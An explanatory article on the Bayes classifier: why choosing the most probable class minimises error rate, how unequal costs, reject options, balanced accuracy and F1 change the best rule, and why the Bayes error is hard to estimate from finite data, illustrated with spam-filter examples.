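# Choosing the most probable class: why it minimises classification error, and why it is hard to do from finite data

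## Classifiers, error rates and class probabilities

Classification means assigning an item to one of a fixed number of categories based on its observable properties. A mail program sorts messages into spam and wanted mail, a physician decides from test results whether a patient is sick or healthy, and a bank decides from a scanned signature whether a cheque is real or forged. These decisions can be wrong, and statisticians usually judge a classification method by how often it errs. The Bayes classifier assigns each item to the category that is most probable given its observed properties, and no other rule that uses the same properties errs less often.

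Applying the rule requires knowing the probabilities, which in practice nobody does. When Abraham Wald treated classification as a problem of optimal decision in 1939, he assumed a known probability model. By the 1960s, researchers in pattern recognition had turned to methods that start from past examples alone.

### Inputs, classes and mistakes

An item's input, x, is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe its observed properties. An image's features are one number per pixel, while an e-mail's might be a count for each word and a code for the sender. The item's category is its class, y, which is one of K possible classes. A classifier is a function h that takes an input and returns one of the K classes, always the same class for the same input. It therefore divides the set of all possible inputs into K regions, one for each class (Davenport and Romberg, 2017, *The Bayes Classifier*).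 If two items have identical inputs but different classes, every classifier is wrong about at least one of them.

A single mistake is thus a poor reason to reject a classifier, and the usual yardstick is an average over many cases. The 0/1 loss assigns a penalty to each case:

loss(h(x), y) = 0 if h(x) = y, and 1 if h(x) ≠ y.

Now regard the next case as a random draw from the population of cases, with input X and class Y (capitals mark quantities that vary by chance). The error rate of h is the probability that h is wrong on this new case,

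L(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y),

and it equals the expected 0/1 loss, because the average of many zeros and ones is the proportion of ones.

The 0/1 loss does not suit every purpose. Columbia University's lecture slides *Statistical models for prediction* (2023) use a spam filter as an example. A spam message in the inbox is a mild annoyance, while an important message in the spam folder can do serious harm, yet the 0/1 loss is 1 for either mistake. When some mistakes are worse than others, the rule with the lowest error rate may not be the best one for the user.

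The error rate depends on the classifier and on the whole population of cases, so calculating it exactly requires knowing that population. One can estimate it by setting aside m cases whose classes are known, running the classifier on them and finding the proportion it gets wrong. If the true error rate is θ, this proportion varies around θ with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance fluctuation) of √(θ(1 − θ)/m). For a classifier that errs on 20% of new cases, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.4 points with 10,000. The formula holds only for test cases that were not used to build the classifier, since it may do well on cases that were by reproducing their recorded classes.

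### The training sample

Most classifiers are built from data. A training sample consists of n past cases with known inputs and classes, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The classes may come from later observation, as when a weather service records whether it rained, or from an expert who labelled each input. A learning method turns the sample into a classifier, and a different sample would have produced a different classifier with a different error rate. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in their standard textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, study the error rate with the sample held fixed, because a user has to use the data at hand and gains little from knowing the average error rate over possible samples.

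The standard assumption is that the training cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will meet later (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). The Columbia slides illustrate each part of the assumption with an example that violates it. Training cases from a population unrelated to the future cases are no guide to them, and a sample made by copying one case n times contains no more information than that one case.

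Devroye and colleagues call the assumption "a very strong assumption indeed", but they adopt it because they consider the search for a good classifier hopeless without some assurance that the sample is representative, and because simple models are easier to understand. The assumption can fail for spam, for example. Senders change their wording to get past filters, so the messages of one spring are not a random sample of the messages of the next.

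### Why one input can belong to several classes

Usually the input does not fully determine the class, so no classifier can be right every time. If it always did, the only difficulty would be finding the perfect classifier.

Often the doubt comes from a missing feature. Devroye and colleagues give the example of a physician who measures only the water content of a patient's body. Two dehydrated patients have the same x, though one drank too little in hot weather and the other has severe diarrhoea. They also construct a numerical example, in which a student passes a course exactly when T + B + E < 7. Here T is the student's average hours of television, B the number of beers per day, and E a quantity that sums up laziness, learning difficulties and the like. Anyone who had all three numbers could predict every result. An observer who has only T and B has to reckon with the spread of E among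 students. If E follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 (small values are common, large ones increasingly rare) and is unrelated to T and B, then

P(pass | T, B) = 1 − e^−(7 − T − B) when T + B < 7, and 0 otherwise.

The vertical bar means "given". A student with T + B = 3 passes with probability 0.98, one with T + B = 5 with probability 0.86, and one with T + B = 6.5 with probability 0.39. The pass rule is deterministic, and these probabilities arise only because the observer does not know E.

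The same point applies to a die, as Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, explain. To an observer who measures nothing, the roll is random. To one who could measure the die's starting position and every movement, it would be predictable. Whether doubt about a class is irreducible therefore depends on which features are available. Write z for the unmeasured features. The probability of a class given x alone is then an average over the values that z might have:

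P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, call messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail "gray mail". They cite an estimate that two-thirds of users want unsolicited commercial mail from firms they have already done business with, while one-third consider it spam. Let x be the text of such a message and z the recipient's preference. Given both, the class is certain, so P(spam | x, z) is 0 or 1. Given the text alone, P(spam | x) = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

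Gray mail, which some recipients consider spam and others want, is common. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, examined 2,672,222 messages that volunteer Hotmail users received in April and May 2007 and labelled as spam or good. Software grouped near-identical messages into campaigns, and campaigns with at least five messages made up 31.7% of the total. Because everyone in a campaign receives practically the same text, the proportion of recipients who chose "spam" estimates P(spam | x), though only roughly when the campaign has just five messages. Only a third of the campaign messages belonged to campaigns on which all recipients agreed. Some of the disagreement may be careless labelling, so Chang and colleagues also give a narrower count: 25.4% of campaign messages came from campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients labelled as spam. Adding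 a simple model of each user's preferences to the filter removed part of the uncertainty, and the filter caught up to 40% more of the spam in gray mail at settings that rarely misfile wanted messages.

In other cases the item itself is ambiguous. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recruited 480 people to relabel images from two collections of digits, including MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. About six people judged each image, choosing "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They did not all agree on 39.63% of the MNIST images in the relabelled subset, though this figure does not apply to MNIST as a whole. Most of the disagreement was mild, since the most popular label differed from the original one for only about 3% of the images.

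Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators truly disagree, the proportions of their votes estimate P(y|x) far better than any single vote does. One of their data sources, CIFAR-10H, provides such proportions, with more than 500,000 human judgments on 10,000 photographs, or about 50 per photograph. Their argument is sound if y is the label that a randomly chosen person would give. MNIST's original labels, however, record which digit the writer was writing. Under that definition, a carelessly written 4 that most readers take for a 9 is still a 4, and the readers' votes estimate a different quantity. P(y|x) therefore has a definite value only once y has been defined.

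### Class probabilities and Bayes' theorem

The posterior class probability P(y|x) is the probability that a case belongs to class y given that its input is x. In a large population it is the proportion of class y among all cases with that input. For each x there are K such probabilities, and they add up to 1. With two classes, coded 0 and 1, a single number suffices, and the usual symbol for it is η (the Greek letter eta):

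η(x) = P(y = 1 | x), so that P(y = 0 | x) = 1 − η(x).

"Posterior" means "after seeing the input". The probability of a class before seeing the input is its class prior, P(y), which is how common the class is in a particular population. In the Hotmail sample, 58.1% of messages were labelled "spam". Kaspersky (2026), a security company, reports that 44.99% of global e-mail traffic in 2025 was spam. These figures describe different streams of mail, so they do not show a trend. The Hotmail sample, for instance, left out a lot of mail from known spammers, which the system deleted before sampling.

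The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) gives the frequency of each input within a class, for example the proportion of spam messages that contain a certain word. If a feature varies continuously, like temperature, any exact value has probability zero, so p(x|y) is a density, and the area under its curve over a range of values is the probability of that range. The formulas have the same form in both cases.

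Bayes' theorem connects these quantities. The proportion of all cases that have both class y and input x is P(y) × p(x|y). It is also p(x) × P(y|x), where p(x) is the proportion of all cases with input x. Setting the two products equal and dividing by p(x) gives

P(y | x) = p(x | y) P(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ_k p(x | k) P(k)

and the sum runs over all K classes.

Lee's *Notes on Naive Bayes Classifiers for Spam Filtering* includes an exercise on Bayes' theorem in which 40% of all e-mails are spam, and the word "viagra" occurs in 10% of spam and 0.5% of other mail. Among 1,000 messages, 40 of the 400 spam messages and 3 of the 600 others would contain the word, so P(spam | word) = 40/43 ≈ 0.93.

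The prior matters as much as the word. Because the word is 20 times as frequent in spam as in other mail, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20, whatever the prior odds. With a prior of 40%, the odds go from 2:3 to 40:3. In a well-protected mailbox where only 4% of messages are spam, they go from 1:24 to 20:24, so the posterior probability is about 0.45 and the message is slightly more likely not to be spam.

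Bayes' theorem, the Bayes classifier and naive Bayes are easily confused. Bayes' theorem is an identity that holds for any probabilities. The Bayes classifier is a decision rule that can be applied to posterior probabilities however they were obtained. Naive Bayes estimates those probabilities by treating the features as independent of one another within each class.

### An example with three groups of e-mail

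The calculations below use a small invented example. Suppose a filter can determine only which of three groups a message belongs to, so the input x has three possible values.

| Group (x) | Share of all e-mails | P(spam given x) | P(not spam given x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 30% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Of every 100 messages in group B, about 60 are spam, and no feature available to the filter separates them from the other 40.

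If the designer of the filter knows every number in the table, which rule for sorting the messages has the lowest error rate? More realistically, the designer has only a limited number of labelled messages and must estimate the probabilities from them. How much does this raise the error rate?

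## Why the most probable class is the best answer

A designer who knows every number in the table can find the best rule one group at a time. In group B, 40% of messages are good and 60% are spam, so the filter is wrong 40% of the time if it labels them "spam" and 60% of the time if it labels them "not spam". "Spam" is therefore the better answer for group B, whatever the filter does with groups A and C.

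### The proof

The general argument runs the same way. Fix an input x and suppose that a classifier answers class k there. The answer is right when the case belongs to class k, which has probability P(k|x), so the probability of a mistake at this input is

P(mistake | x) = 1 − P(k | x).

The designer has no control over the probabilities and can choose only k. A mistake is least likely for the class with the highest P(k|x). The Bayes classifier, written h*, makes this choice at every input:

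h*(x) = argmax_k P(k | x),

where "argmax" stands for the value of k at which the expression after it is largest.

The step from one input to the whole population is an average. The error rate of a classifier h is its probability of a mistake at each input, weighted by how common the input is:

L(h) = Σ_x p(x) [1 − P(h(x) | x)].

For continuous features an integral replaces the sum. Subtracting the error rate of the Bayes classifier gives

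L(h) − L(h*) = Σ_x p(x) [P(h*(x) | x) − P(h(x) | x)].

No bracketed term can be negative, because P(h*(x)|x) is the largest of the K probabilities at x. The difference is therefore zero or positive, so no classifier has a lower error rate than h*.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, the number of features or how the features are related. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible chance of error at each input, not just on average, so no other rule would do better for a user who encounters only some of the inputs.

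In the e-mail example, the Bayes classifier answers "spam" for groups A and B and "not spam" for group C. Its error rate is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.185,

or 18.5%. A filter that answers "spam" only for group A errs on 24.5% of messages, and one that answers "spam" for everything errs on 30.5%. Of the 18.5 mistakes that the Bayes classifier makes per 100 messages, 12 come from group B, where its answer is right only 60% of the time. The most probable class need not be very probable. With ten classes, a class with probability 0.15 can be the best answer available, and it is then wrong 85% of the time.

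With two classes, the rule is to answer 1 when η(x) > 1/2. In the example of the student's television hours T and daily beers B, the probability of passing exceeds 1/2 when T + B is below 7 − ln 2, or about 6.31, so the rule predicts a pass below that value and a fail above it.

### Ties and random answers

If two classes share the highest probability at some input, the bracket in the proof is zero for either answer. A population can therefore have several Bayes classifiers, and every rule for breaking ties gives the same error rate.

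Always answering "spam" for a group that is 40% good mail may look too rigid. Would it be better to reflect the doubt by answering "spam" for 60% of these messages, chosen at random, and "not spam" for the rest? It would be worse. Suppose that at input x a classifier answers k with probability q_k, without any further information about the case. Its chance of being right is

Σ_k q_k P(k | x).

This is a weighted average of the K posterior probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it.

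A classifier that draws its answer at random from P(y|x) has q_k = P(k|x), so its probability of error is 1 − Σ_k P(k|x)². At an input with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it errs with probability 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, whereas the more probable class is wrong only 30% of the time. The extra 12 points arise because 30% of draws produce the less probable class, which is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. Across the three e-mail groups, drawing answers this way raises the error rate from 18.5% to about 25.6%.

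### Where the rule came from

Statisticians had a two-class version before anyone built a machine to apply it. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted several early papers on the subject. In one of them, from 1968, Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey attribute to B. L. Welch (1939) the rule of assigning an individual to group 1 when

f₁(x) / f₂(x) > c,

where f₁ and f₂ are the class-conditional densities of the two groups. The cut-off c depends on the costs of the two mistakes and on the proportions of the groups in the population. If the mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is P(2)/P(1). The condition then becomes f₁(x)P(1) > f₂(x)P(2), and dividing both sides by p(x) turns it into a comparison of posterior class probabilities.

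C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out the rule for any number of classes in a 1957 paper on machines that read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. The machine converted each printed character into an electrical signal and sampled its voltage at several points. Worn print and electrical noise distorted the signal, so it rarely matched the ideal signal of any character exactly. Chow treated the problem as one of statistical decision, drawing on Wald's 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* and on work by David Van Meter and David Middleton, who had applied the same theory to receiving signals through noise. For each possible character, Chow's machine multiplied the character's prior by the density of the observed voltages given that character, then picked the character with the largest product.

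Chow's framework was more general than this rule. It allowed random decisions, though Chow showed that the best rule does not need them. It allowed different penalties for different mistakes, because reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. It also allowed the machine to refuse to read a character. Answering with the most probable class is the best rule when all mistakes carry the same penalty and the machine must always answer.

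### What the proof takes for granted

The proof rests on four premises:

- every mistake costs the same (the 0/1 loss);
- the classifier has to answer;
- the answer at one input places no restriction on the answer at any other, and the total score is a sum over inputs;
- the probabilities P(y|x) are known, and they hold for the cases that the classifier will meet.

Practitioners can satisfy the fourth condition least often. Chow acknowledged that a realistic estimate of the noise statistics is usually "not easy to obtain". The other three conditions can fail even when every probability is known exactly, and then the most probable class may not be the best answer.

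### Mistakes with unequal costs

Let l0 be the cost of answering class 1 when the true class is 0, and l1 the cost of answering class 0 when the true class is 1. Correct answers cost nothing. At input x, the answer 1 has an expected cost of (1 − η(x)) l0 and the answer 0 has an expected cost of η(x) l1. The answer 1 is cheaper when

η(x) > l0 / (l0 + l1).

When both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Suppose class 1 is spam and deleting a good message is nine times as bad as letting a spam message through. The threshold becomes 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the filter should delete only the messages in group A.

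The filter with the threshold of 0.9 makes more errors than the Bayes classifier, but its total loss is about a third as large if a missed spam message counts as 1 unit of loss and a deleted good message as 9. For every 100 messages, the Bayes classifier deletes 14.5 good messages and misses 4 spam messages, which gives an error rate of 18.5% and a loss of 134.5 units. The filter deletes 2.5 good messages and misses 22 spam messages, which gives an error rate of 24.5% and a loss of 44.5 units.

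The same proof works after this change. The designer still fixes x, finds the best answer there and averages over x, but minimises a different quantity. Suppose there are K classes, and let C(k, j) be the cost of answering k when the true class is j. The best answer at x is then the k with the lowest expected cost Σ_j P(j|x) C(k, j). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that if one answer costs no more than another whatever the true class is, a classifier never needs the second answer, however probable the second class is.

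Costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction of a dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Setting the two expected values equal gives the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse:

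(20 + 0.02a) / (40 + 1.02a).

The bank should refuse a $10 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 3.8%. It should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase that is 96% likely to be legitimate.

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises the cost table published with a set of German loan applications, which charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so both entries for "refuse" should be equal. The published table therefore misstates the bank's total gain or loss, but it leads to the same decision about each applicant as a corrected table would, because the choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their costs for each true class. Under both tables,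 the bank should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6.

Some practitioners keep the threshold at 1/2 and change the training sample instead. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of class 0 cases by t/(1 − t) is equivalent to using a threshold of t. With t = 0.9, each good message counts nine times. Elkan nevertheless advised against changing the sample for the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, because it had little effect on the classifiers they produced. Elkan recommended estimating the probabilities from the original sample and then applying the threshold.

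### Declining to answer

A machine that cannot read a cheque can pass it to a clerk. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0, and declining costs t, whatever the true class. At input x the best answer has an expected cost of 1 − max_k P(k|x). Declining is cheaper when this exceeds t, so the best rule is to

answer with the most probable class if max_k P(k|x) ≥ 1 − t, and decline otherwise.

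Chow derived this rule in the 1957 paper and studied its consequences in a 1970 paper, also in Agrawala's collection. The highest of K class probabilities is never below 1/K, so the classifier never abstains when t is 1 − 1/K or more, which is 1/2 for two classes. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates the result for general costs, where the classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining.

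With t = 0.3, the e-mail filter answers for groups A and C and leaves group B to the user. It declines 30% of all messages and misclassifies 6.5%, which is 9.3% of those it answers. Its expected loss falls from 0.185 to 0.065 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.155 per message. By declining the 30 messages of group B, the filter avoids 12 mistakes but gives up 18 correct answers.

Chow's 1970 paper also contains a less obvious result: the share of cases declined at each t determines the error rate. In the e-mail example, group B goes from "declined" to "answered" as t rises past 0.4, group C as t rises past 0.2, and group A as t rises past 0.05. Multiplying each group's share by the value of t at which it switches gives

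0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.185,

which is the error rate of the classifier that always answers. In general, the error rate at a given t is the sum of all such products up to that t. A machine can count the cases it declines, whereas finding its mistakes takes a person who checks the answers, so the formula could save a lot of work.

The formula is valid only if the probabilities are right. Chow suggested testing them by comparing the trade-off between errors and rejections that they imply with the one measured on real cases. A gap between the two is a sign that the assumed probabilities are wrong. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class did better on a set of remote-sensing images.

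### Scores that depend on all the cases at once

The proof relies on choosing the best answer for each input independently, which is impossible if the answer for one input constrains the answer for another. Suppose that a crude filter cannot tell group B from group C and must give both the same answer. Answering "spam" for both makes 28 mistakes per 100 messages, and answering "not spam" for both makes 22. The best available rule is therefore to answer "not spam" for both, even though messages in group B are more likely to be spam.

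With some popular scores, the effect of one answer depends on the other answers. People often use these scores when one class is rare, because the error rate can then be uninformative. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of the sick and 4% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, 80 sick and 396 healthy people test positive, so P(sick | positive) = 80/476, or about 0.17. The most probable class is therefore "healthy" for everyone, whatever the test result. Always answering "healthy" gives an error rate of 1% but finds none of the sick, while answering "sick" only after a positive test gives an error rate of 4.2% and finds 80% of them.

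*A new framework for optimal classifier design* (2013) describes such minimum-error rules as strongly biased towards the majority class. Classifiers built from data have the same bias. Elkan notes that when all but one of the classes are rare, C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, often prunes its tree until it predicts the common class for every case. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule that never finds a patient does have the lowest error rate. A user who dislikes the result must want something other than a low error rate. If missing a patient is far worse than a false alarm, the threshold l0/(l0 + l1) already solves the problem.

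Users who cannot put a figure on the costs often choose balanced accuracy, which is the proportion of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. Write π for the class prior P(y = 1). For two classes, a correct answer in class 1 then counts in proportion to 1/π and a correct answer in class 0 in proportion to 1/(1 − π). At input x, the answer 1 earns η(x)/π and the answer 0 earns (1 − η(x))/(1 − π). The first is larger exactly when

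η(x) > π.

A classifier maximises balanced accuracy by predicting class 1 whenever the probability of class 1 given the input exceeds its prior probability. In the disease example, this classifier predicts "sick" after every positive test, and its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.96)/2 = 88%, compared with 50% for the classifier that never predicts "sick".

With K classes, the same reasoning means choosing the class with the highest ratio P(k|x)/P(k). Neural networks usually produce a score for each class that equals the logarithm of its probability, apart from a constant. The corresponding correction, logit adjustment, subtracts the logarithm of the class frequency from each score, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes. It is common in image recognition with a few frequent classes and many rare ones. *BAPE* (2025) notes that test sets in that field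 typically contain equally many images of each class. On these test sets, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and the class priors differ from those of the training sample.

A threshold equal to the class prior depends on the whole population. In the e-mail example, 69.5% of all messages are spam, so the threshold is 0.695 and the best answer for group B, at 0.60, is "not spam". If the mix changes to 20% from group A, 30% from group B and 50% from group C, only 47% of the mail is spam, and the best answer for group B becomes "spam", although group B itself has not changed. Under the 0/1 loss, the best answer for group B is "spam" in either mix.

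The F1 score depends on the population in a more complicated way. It combines precision (the proportion of the answers "1" that are right) with recall (the proportion of class 1 that the classifier finds) and equals

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the share of cases that belong to class 1 and get the answer 1, FP is the share that wrongly get the answer 1, and FN is the share that wrongly get the answer 0. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, when the probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1.

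The denominator of F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) is the share of cases that get the answer 1 plus the share that belong to class 1. Switching the answer from 0 to 1 for a small group of cases with share m and probability η of class 1 adds 2mη to the numerator and m to the denominator. This raises F1 exactly when the ratio of the two additions, 2η, is larger than F1, which means η > F1/2. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 1/2.

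The best answer for a case therefore depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with probability 0.1. If no other case in the batch has a higher probability, the best answer is 1. In a large batch where every other case has probability 0.5, the highest achievable F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the best answer is 0.

Maximising F1 can also lead to useless answers. Suppose a label applies to 1% of articles and the classifier has no information about which ones. To minimise the error rate, it should never assign the label, which makes it wrong on 1% of articles. Lipton and colleagues proved that to maximise F1, it should assign the label to every article. It is then wrong on 99% of them, but its F1 is about 0.02, compared with 0 if it never assigns the label. They examined this effect for the biomedical literature, where indexers choose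 from 26,853 subject terms. If a classifier has lost the features that identify the rare terms, maximising the average F1 over all terms leads it to assign those terms frequently.

The table below compares four rules on the original e-mail mix. Which rule is best depends on the score used. In the cost column, a deleted good message counts as 9 and a missed spam message as 1.

| Groups answered "spam" | Error rate | Cost per 100 messages | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
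|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 69.5 | 50.0% | 0 |
| A | 24.5% | 44.5 | 80.1% | 0.795 |
| A and B | 18.5% | 134.5 | 73.4% | 0.876 |
| A, B and C | 30.5% | 274.5 | 50.0% | 0.820 |

Every best rule in this table compares η(x) with a threshold. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, proved that the best rule has this form for every score that depends only on the shares of right and wrong answers in each class and never falls when a wrong answer becomes right, though the rule may have to answer at random at inputs where η(x) exactly equals the threshold.

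Their example is a population with a single possible input and a score equal to TP × TN, where TP and TN are the shares of all cases correctly answered 1 and 0. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero because one of the two factors is zero. A classifier that randomly answers 1 half the time scores above zero. Random answers cannot help under the 0/1 loss because that score is a plain average over inputs, but TP × TN is not.

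A limit on one kind of mistake has the same effect. Suppose that a filter may delete at most 10% of the good mail and should catch as much spam as possible. Good mail makes up 30.5 of every 100 messages, so the filter may delete at most 3.05 good messages per 100. Group A contains 2.5 good messages and group B contains 12, so the best filter deletes all of group A and about 4.6% of group B, chosen at random.

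A best threshold does not always exist. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) derives an equation, based on the score, the class prior and the class-conditional distributions, that the best threshold must satisfy if one exists. The equation has a solution for Yule's coefficients, which measure the association between the answers and the true classes, but no classifier attains the highest score under a standard model with normally distributed features. Menon et al. showed in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification Under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, applying a threshold chosen from data to suitable probability estimates gives a classifier whose balanced accuracy approaches the best possible value as the sample grows.

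### The most probable parameter and the most probable sequence

Choosing the most probable class is different from choosing the most probable parameters, which are the unknown numbers in a probability model. A common way to fit a model is to select the parameter value that is most probable given the data, but this value may not lead to the most probable class. Suppose that three models remain plausible, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 for the next case, and the other two give it 0.1. The most probable model favours class 1, but the probability of class 1 averaged over the three is 0.36 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.42, so class 0 is the better answer.

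The proof does not carry over to parameters because a parameter is usually continuous. Any exact value then has probability zero, so scoring a guess as right or wrong is not useful. The peak of the density also depends on the scale, so the peak for a variance generally does not correspond to the peak for its logarithm. Renumbering the classes, however, does not change which class is most probable.

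The other rule concerns sequences of labels, such as the digits of an account number or the parts of speech in a sentence. Take two positions, each with the label 0 or 1, and suppose that the possible sequences have these probabilities given the input:

P(00) = 0.4, P(10) = 0.3, P(11) = 0.3.

The most probable whole sequence is 00, but choosing the most probable label at each position gives 10. At the first position, the label 1 has probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and at the second, the label 0 has probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

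The answers 00 and 10 are both optimal, for different definitions of a mistake. If y is the whole sequence and any wrong label makes it worthless, as in an account number, then 00 is best because it is right with probability 0.4, compared with 0.3 for 10. If each wrong label counts separately, 10 is best because it has 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 wrong labels on average, compared with 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for 00. Choosing the most probable label at each position can produce an impossible sequence. If exactly one of three messages is fraudulent and each is equally likely to be, "not fraudulent" is the best answer for each message, with probability 2/3, but the three answers together are certainly wrong.

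## The Bayes error: the lowest error rate any classifier can reach

The Bayes classifier in the e-mail example uses the true probabilities and still misclassifies 18.5% of messages. This error rate is called the Bayes error, usually written L*, and no classifier using the same features can have a lower one. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds L*. A filter that misclassifies 20% of these messages has an excess error of 1.5 percentage points, so a better design using the same features could avoid at most 1.5 of its 20 mistakes per 100 messages.

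### Formulas

At an input x, the Bayes classifier errs with probability 1 − max_k P(k|x). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over the population,

L* = E[1 − max_k P(k | X)],

where E stands for the average (expected value) over random cases. With two classes, the chance of a mistake at x is the smaller of the two class probabilities, so

L* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))].

The Bayes error lies between 0 and 1 − 1/K for K classes, so it is at most 1/2 for two classes. It also never exceeds the error rate of always predicting the most common class.

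Bayes' theorem turns the two-class formula into a measure of overlap. With class prior π,

L* = ∫ min(π p(x|1), (1 − π) p(x|0)) dx.

L* is the area where the two classes' density curves overlap, after each curve is scaled by how common its class is. It is zero when no input occurs in both classes.

The Bayes classifier depends only on η, but its error rate L* also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose that a student who studies x hours a week passes with probability x/(c + x), where c is a constant. The best rule predicts a pass when x exceeds c. If every student studies exactly c hours, any prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, so L* is 1/2. If study hours are spread evenly from 0 to 4c, L* falls to about 0.306, because many students' hours are far enough from c to make predictions fairly reliable.

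### Dependence on the features

The Bayes error depends on which features the classifier observes, as well as on how the data are generated. In the earlier example, a student passes exactly when T + B + E < 7. If T, B and E are independent and T and B follow the same exponential distribution as E, the lowest possible error rate depends on which of the three the observer can measure.

| Features available | Best rule: predict a pass when | Bayes error |
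|---|---|---|
| T, B and E | T + B + E < 7 | 0 |
| T and B | T + B < 6.31 | 0.0200 |
| T | T < 5.32 | 0.0271 |
| none | always | 0.0296 |

The textbook that the example comes from gives an error rate of 0.0224 for T alone, but its formula evaluates to 0.0271. For T and B, the sum s = T + B has density s e^(−s), and a student with s below 7 fails with probability e^(−(7 − s)). Students who are predicted to pass but fail contribute 0.0181 to the error rate, and those who are predicted to fail but pass contribute 0.0018.

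Taking away a feature never lowers the Bayes error, since an observer who has the feature can always ignore it. It raises the Bayes error when the feature would sometimes have changed the best answer. For example, the Bayes error is 24.5% for the crude e-mail filter, which cannot tell group B from group C, and 18.5% for the filter that can. A reversible change, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the Bayes error. Shrinking a photograph discards information, so it can raise the Bayes error. These results apply to classifiers that know the probabilities, and a classifier built from a small sample may do better with fewer features.

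### Why it is hard to measure

The error rate of any classifier is an upper limit on L*, and test cases are enough to estimate that rate. Finding a lower limit is much harder, because it requires showing that no classifier, including those nobody has tried, could have an error rate below that limit.

No method can estimate the Bayes error, L*, accurately from a finite sample for every population. Consider two populations with the same very large set of possible inputs, all equally common. In one, a fair coin toss decides the class of each case, so L* = 1/2. In the other, a fair coin toss decides the class of each input, and every case with that input has that class, so L* = 0. Unless some input occurs twice, a labelled sample from either population is a list of different inputs with random labels, so an analyst cannot tell which population it came from. With 1,000 cases and 10 million possible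 inputs, the chance of a repeat is only about 5%.

Without a repeat, the analyst has to give the same estimate for both populations. Its distances from the true values, 0 and 1/2, add up to at least 1/2, so the average error is at least 1/4. Increasing M makes repeats arbitrarily rare. Therefore, for every sample size, every estimation method and every ε > 0, there is a population for which the expected error is at least 1/4 − ε. Always guessing 1/4, whatever the data, is never wrong by more than 1/4 because L* lies between 0 and 1/2, so no method does noticeably better than that guess in the worst case.

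There are two ways to decide between the coin-toss population and the fixed-class population. One is to assume that similar inputs have similar class probabilities, which rules out the fixed-class population. The other is to obtain several labels for the same input, because two labels for one input differ half the time in the coin-toss population and never in the fixed-class population.

### Bounds from the nearest neighbour

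The nearest-neighbour rule finds the training input that is closest to the new input and answers with its class. As the sample grows, this neighbour moves closer and closer to x, until its class is in effect a second random draw with the same probability η(x). The rule errs when the two draws differ, just like the classifier that draws its answer at random from P(y|x). With two classes this has probability 2η(1 − η), so the error rate of the rule approaches

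L_NN = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))].

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved this in 1967 under continuity conditions, and later work extended it to every distribution. In the e-mail example, L_NN is about 25.6%.

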